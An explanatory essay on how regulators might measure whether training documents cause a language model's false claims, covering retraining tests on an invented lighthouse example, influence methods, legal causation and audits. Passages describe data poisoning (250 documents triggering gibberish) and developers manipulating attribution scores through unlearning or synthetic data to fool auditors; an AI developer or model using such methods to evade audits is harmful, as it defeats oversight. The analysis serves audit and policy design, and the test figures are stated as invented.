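Souly and colleagues reported that 250 documents, only 0.00016% of the training tokens, made a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. A 5% limit allows about 31,000 times that share. A regulator could set a much lower limit, but the share of data also doesn't show how much removing it would change the model. Rosser and Lee removed up to a quarter of a fine-tuning dataset, choosing the examples that looked most responsible for the behaviours they studied, and most of those behaviours hardly changed.

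Datasets with the same share of bad examples can have very different effects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, every example in the main dataset was bad advice. Yet up to 60% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on one 5% subset, compared with only 20% after training on another subset of the same size. Another dataset in the same experiments was half good advice. WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe text, identified the bad half almost perfectly, and better than EK-FAC did. Yet removing examples by their EK-FAC scores changed the model's behaviour at least as much as removing them by their WildGuard scores.

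Training examples can cause false outputs even when an inspector looking for falsehoods in them would find none. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned from examples of correcting users' false statements and then also rejected true ones. Removing some of those examples reduced the problem, as did adding examples in which the model accepted a true statement.

An authority can apply a share limit with little effort before training starts. The limit may keep out sources that are mostly illegal material, but the authority can't use it to tell whether the remaining data will make a model repeat a particular falsehood.

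### A test for one claim

A test based on contribution would have to specify six things in advance. The version below and all the results that follow are invented.

| Item | Corvane test |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Gustave Eiffel designed the Corvane lighthouse", with a list of wordings that count as asserting it |
| Behaviour score | Share of 2,000 sampled answers that assert the claim, with web search switched off |
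| Group of documents | Every training document that asserts the claim, including copies and translations, but not pages that mention it to reject it |
| Comparison run | The whole training process repeated without the group, with the same starting values and the same order for the other documents |
| Threshold | A rise of 10 percentage points |
| Confidence level | 95%, calculated from pairs of runs with different seeds |

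If the whole confidence interval is above 10 points, the company must leave the documents out of its next model. If the whole interval is below 10 points, it does not have to. If the interval includes 10, the test is inconclusive.

Suppose the company trains six pairs of models:

| Pair | With the pages | Without the pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 9% | 51 points |
| 2 | 64% | 5% | 59 points |
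| 3 | 58% | 14% | 44 points |
| 4 | 66% | 8% | 58 points |
| 5 | 61% | 12% | 49 points |
| 6 | 63% | 6% | 57 points |
| Average | 62% | 9% | 53 points |

The differences have a standard deviation of 6.0 points, so the standard error of their average is 6.0 / √6, or 2.4 points. With only six pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors, or about six points, in each direction. The pages therefore raised the rate by 53 points, give or take about six, which is far above the threshold.

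A smaller effect would be harder to judge. If another group of pages raised the rate of a different false claim by 12 points on average, with the same spread, the interval would run from about 6 to 18 points and include the 10-point threshold. Narrowing it to 2 points either side of the average would take 37 pairs, or 74 training runs. Many cases would then depend on who had the burden of proof. The company would gain from few runs and noisy results if the authority had to prove the effect, but would have a reason to pay for more runs if it had to prove that the effect was below 10 points.

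The auditor should also repeat the test with unrelated pages removed, as a control. *GRASP* (2026), which presents an attribution method for pretraining data, recommends reporting such controls, along with uncertainty and known failures, whenever attribution informs decisions about data.

A law that refers to "the influence of a document" would also need to specify how to calculate it. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues calculated influence on a simple image classifier in two ways. The first was to take one small training step on an example. The second was to give the example slightly more weight and let the model reach its new best fit. The two resulting rankings of the training data were almost unrelated.

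The Corvane test averages over training seeds, which suits a rule about the company's next model. For a complaint about the model already on the market, the company could train a matching model without the pages, but comparing a single pair of models gives no error bar.

### When retraining costs too much

Twelve training runs are practical for some stages. *GAW-PO* reports 40 GPU-hours per run, so a test of preference data would take about 480 GPU-hours. Few companies would pretrain a large model twelve times to settle a single dispute, so a test of pretraining data would have to rely on estimates.

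An acceptable estimate would have to be calibrated in the unit the law uses. The company could predict the effect of removing each of 50 groups of documents from a smaller model's training data, with a 90% interval for each prediction, and then retrain to check. About 45 of the 50 measured effects should fall inside their intervals, though anything from 41 to 49 would be within normal chance variation. Many of the groups should have effects near the threshold, where an error could change the verdict. Good calibration on a small model might not carry over to a large one, because the scores in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* worked best on the model that produced them.

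The verdict also shouldn't depend on which seed the company analyses. When testing noise correction, Vary and colleagues made estimates with some seeds and checked them with others, and a regulator could require the same separation. The regulator shouldn't set the threshold in μ, the measure of detectability, because a company could lower μ by making its training more erratic.

Duplicates are a problem even for exact retraining. In the ten-page example, where three pages are enough to teach the claim, suppose the auditor's search finds only seven. The comparison model still trains on the other three and still makes the claim, so the measured effect of the seven is zero. The auditor therefore needs to estimate how many copies the search misses, for instance by planting reworded copies in the search index and counting how many the search finds. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to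 Data Attribution* scores groups of training examples by how much more uncertain the model becomes without them, and favours varied groups over near-copies. That could help the auditor find independent sources of a claim, but the auditor would have to add the copies back to the group before the removal test.

Even developers who want traceable models have found the curvature calculation too demanding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that it was intractable at the size of its model, so the developers retrieve similar passages instead.

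### What an outside auditor would need

The company could run the test on its own computers, so the auditor wouldn't need to take the training data away. The auditor would choose the claims, questions and seeds, and watch the runs. *GRASP* warns that publishing tables of influence scores can expose sensitive text or reveal what a dataset contains, so the auditor could publish only the verdict and the interval and keep the scores confidential.

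The auditor would also want to know where each influential document came from and which filters it passed through. *Traceprop* (2026) reports that existing attribution tools don't connect to records of data history, and the tools that keep those records don't calculate attribution scores. Someone would have to match the scores to the records by hand.

If a company refuses to disclose its data, an auditor with access to the model's weights can look for statistical signs that it trained on a known dataset. *idSCD* (2026) proposes one way to do this but describes its results as evidence, not definitive proof, especially in legal settings. An auditor who has a set of candidate documents can search it for sources. *DataDignity*, by Li and colleagues, also tested a method that uses the model's internal states and needs no training on answers with known sources. It placed a supporting document in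 the top ten 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the best ordinary search, so it might help the auditor assemble the group of documents for the test.

In mid-2024, forecasters expected efficient and accurate attribution for the largest models within two to five years, and thought it very unlikely that governments would require public access to it. Since then, researchers have scored fine-tuning examples for a 70-billion-parameter model, but nobody has shown accurate estimates for the pretraining data of a model that size. Companies have good reason to use attribution internally, because it helps them find data that damages their models. They have less reason to let outsiders use it, because the results could help people sue them. Voluntary adoption will probably start with private debugging, and outside audits will need a legal order or a contract.

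### Choosing a convenient method

The result of a compliance test can also depend on the choice of estimation method. In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. They tested how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method will rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used text embeddings.

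This pattern was stable across seven models and five kinds of task, so a company that dislikes the result from one family of methods can expect a noticeably different ranking from another. Their warning about actors who pick a method to suit their claims matters in practice, because trying several methods also produces false findings by chance. If twelve independent methods each had a 5% chance of wrongly blaming a harmless group of documents, there would be a 46% chance that at least one did so. The figure would be lower for real methods because they overlap. A regulator should still name the method and its settings before anyone sees a result, and require companies to disclose every run.

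Agreement between methods wouldn't prove that they were right, because two methods can share the same error. Schoenegger and Roth deliberately did not check the rankings by retraining.

### Changing the model to change the score

The company should not calculate its own scores. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) showed that whoever trains the model and calculates the scores can secretly train a version that has the influence scores they want and nearly the same test accuracy. Having an independent auditor calculate the scores removes that opportunity, but the company would still have other ways to manipulate them.

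In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) studied proposals to pay authors according to their influence on a model's output. They trained a small model on 20 books, treating 15 as works whose authors were owed payment and five as free to use. They then trained it further on the 15 books while making it unlearn the five. An independent party calculated the scores, and the developer did not know which method that party used or see any results.

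With the strongest unlearning, the 15 authors' share of the payments fell by 62.5% when calculated with TRAK and by 16.7% with LoGra, another gradient method. An AI judge matched the model's text to the right book 82% of the time, up from 67%. Keating and colleagues think the extra training shrank the gradients of the 15 books and unlearning enlarged the gradients of the free books.

In the case of falsehoods, extra training on the Corvane pages could strengthen the false claim while making the pages look less responsible for it. This would be harder for a company to do than the experiment suggests, though. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token in unseen text from the 15 books fell from 68% to 48%, so it had kept the style but lost some of what it had learned. Further training on the 15 books alone, without unlearning, cut the authors' share by only 9% and 7%.

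This manipulation would not work on retraining, which compares the models' answers and doesn't use gradients. But people can also manipulate scores based on real changes in performance. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (May 2026), Gao, Hui and colleagues examined a system in which ten participants train a shared image classifier on their own data. The participant with the lowest Shapley-based score added synthetic images of classes missing from its data, designed to make its updates match the overall direction of training.

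In the best case, that participant rose from tenth place to second, while the classifier's accuracy went from 76.8% to 77.6%. Across nine combinations of datasets and models, it finished between second and seventh. Leave-one-out scores had the same weakness, and a standard defence that discards unusual updates almost never caught the participant. In one combination, accuracy rose from 70% to 77%, so the synthetic images may have been useful. The score would then measure their effect correctly, but it would still reward the participant for images made to suit the formula.

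Unlike the participants in that experiment, who wanted high scores, a publisher accused of spreading a falsehood would want a low one. If the test scored pages separately, the publisher could reduce the original page's leave-one-out effect to zero by posting a few copies elsewhere. Scoring all the pages that contain the claim as one group prevents this, provided the auditor finds the copies.

### Causation in law

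Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, a standard that *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) applies to AI products. For a single training document, this but-for test is a yes-or-no version of the leave-one-out effect. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a similar test for copyright, under which an output depends on a work if the model could no longer produce it once the work was removed. This test is hard to satisfy if taken literally, because a model that samples its answers gives almost any sentence some tiny probability. A court would need to say how unlikely the output must become.

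*Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (2026) discusses a duty to credit every input on which an output "significantly depends". This wording also leaves open how much an output must depend on an input before credit is due.

When any three of ten pages are enough to teach the claim, every page fails the but-for test. Lawyers face the same problem in cases such as two fires that each would have burned down the same house. One solution is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes it, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without that event.

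Any three of the ten Corvane pages are enough to produce the claim, and any two are not, so each page is a cause under the NESS test. If adding a false page never makes the claim less likely, a page passes this test exactly when its Shapley value is above zero. Unlike the yes-or-no test, the Shapley value also measures how much each page contributed, which a court would need to know if it wanted to divide damages.

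*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* objects that the NESS test doesn't define "sufficient", which is a serious problem for language models. In the gradual version of the ten-page example, where each page adds 2 nats, two pages produce the false answer 27% of the time and three pages 73%. Whether two pages are sufficient depends on how often the model must give it. Even with a required rate, an accurate page about iron towers that adds a thousandth of a nat could help some combination of documents reach that rate and count as a cause, so the test would also need a minimum effect.

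Neither test is enough to decide liability. *AUDITA* (2026), an auditing system for AI agents that uses the NESS test, treats duty, breach, causation and harm as parts of one verdict. A contribution metric measures only the causal link from a document to an answer. It doesn't show that the company should have known about the document or that the answer harmed anyone.

### Blaming a stage of training

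In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) propose assigning responsibility to stages of development, such as pretraining or fine-tuning, instead of to documents. A stage's effect is the difference between how the final model behaves and how it would have behaved without that stage's updates. They estimate this without retraining by calculating how each update changed the model, carrying that change forward through the later updates and adding up the results.

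Stages are more practical to test than documents because there are only a few of them, their effects are usually large enough to stand out from the noise, and each often has an identifiable team or company behind it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model in three stages to detect toxic comments. Their estimates of the stages' effects had correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the results of skipping each stage. For a classifier of face photographs, the correlations were 0.55 to 0.84.

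The method is weakest for pretraining, where most false documents are likely to be. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that grows exponentially with the number of training steps left, so early stages are the hardest to judge. Harmful examples are also harder to detect when they are spread evenly through training than when they are concentrated. The method requires the company to have kept its training records. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it works for large models.

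Training stages can also share responsibility for an error, and their separate effects can add up to more than the total effect. Suppose the Corvane pages taught the model the claim in pretraining, and fine-tuning taught it to guess instead of admitting ignorance. If skipping either stage would cut the rate of false answers from 62% to almost zero, each stage has an effect of about 62 percentage points, although skipping both could lower the rate by only 62. The pretraining and fine-tuning teams could each truthfully say that the other could have prevented the error.

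### Judging the answer instead

Evans and colleagues would judge what the system says, which avoids the problem of tracing causes. Their standard prohibits "negligent" falsehoods, meaning those that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

In one version, human evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems each score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and the statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the Eiffel claim would be negligent if the evaluators gave it 0.02 and the benchmark systems gave it 0.15. If the benchmark systems had trained on the same false pages and gave it 0.6, the claim would be just as false but not negligent. The test could therefore miss errors caused by bad data that every company uses. Evans and colleagues suggest that the evaluators could develop their own comparison system for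 domains where all systems tend to make the same false statements.

This standard needs no access to training data, and it covers guesses and sales talk as well as falsehoods copied from documents. It can also be made stricter as systems improve. Evans and colleagues propose certifying systems before release and ruling on complaints afterwards. Certification would probably miss the Corvane error, which would then have to be found through a complaint. Measuring even a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes thousands of test questions, and few of them would be about lighthouses.

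Without a contribution metric, an authority using this standard can order a company to stop the false answer but can't tell whether cleaning the data would help. It also can't divide the cost between the company and a supplier of false data. These limits matter little to someone a chatbot has defamed, so the output standard is the better rule for that person today. A contribution metric would be more useful to a company suing its data supplier, or to a regulator trying to stop the next model from learning the same falsehood.

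### Requiring care, not results

Another approach is to require companies to choose their data carefully and keep records of how they did it, as much of Article 10 of the EU's AI Act does. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* notes that some jurisdictions use the Bolam test where no accepted safety standard exists. Under that test, which comes from English medical negligence law, the question is whether a responsible body of professionals would have accepted the conduct. Companies can meet such a duty before training, and inspectors can check compliance from documents.

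*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proposes a more concrete standard of care for copyright. The provider would pay for infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could check by examining the data. A similar rule for falsehoods would count how often a listed claim appeared. Counting handles duplicates sensibly and needs no retraining. But a false claim is harder to count than copies of a novel because it can be worded in many ways. The copyright proposal also relies on carefully cleaned data and differential privacy.

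A company could meet a duty of care through careful work that achieves nothing. It could document an expensive filter that removes a quarter of its fine-tuning data but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. It could also check every dataset, find no errors and still teach the model to reject true statements. Even a rough contribution metric, tested on small models, would help an inspector tell whether a filter changes the model's behaviour.

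### Who decides what is false?

A contribution test requires someone to first list the false claims. Building records could show who designed the Corvane lighthouse, but other claims depend on exact wording. In the bushfire posts, for example, 183 was the correct number for legal action but not for arson arrests. A carelessly worded entry would cause the test to count accurate reports as bad examples.

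Governments may also use the list to suppress criticism, since the same measurements would work equally well for censorship and for preventing disinformation. According to a note introducing CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of a Chinese draft standard for training data, the draft's definition of safety includes both preventing disinformation and censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or presents China unflatteringly.

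Evans and colleagues take seriously the risk that their own standard could be politically captured. They suggest letting AI systems state unpopular views with suitable doubt, treating many rulings as provisional, and not relying too heavily on precedent. These safeguards are harder to apply to training data. A model can add a caveat to an answer, but if the company has removed every document that makes a claim, the model may not recognise the claim when a user asks about it. Keeping the pages that reject the claim, as the Corvane test does, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

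The most cautious option is to list only statements that a court or data protection authority has already found false. The people running the test would then measure effects without having to decide what is true. If an authority upheld the Norwegian complaint, the list could include the murder story, but it would leave out most vaccine misinformation, because no court has ruled on it. Extending the list to cover that misinformation would give some institution the power to decide what models may learn.
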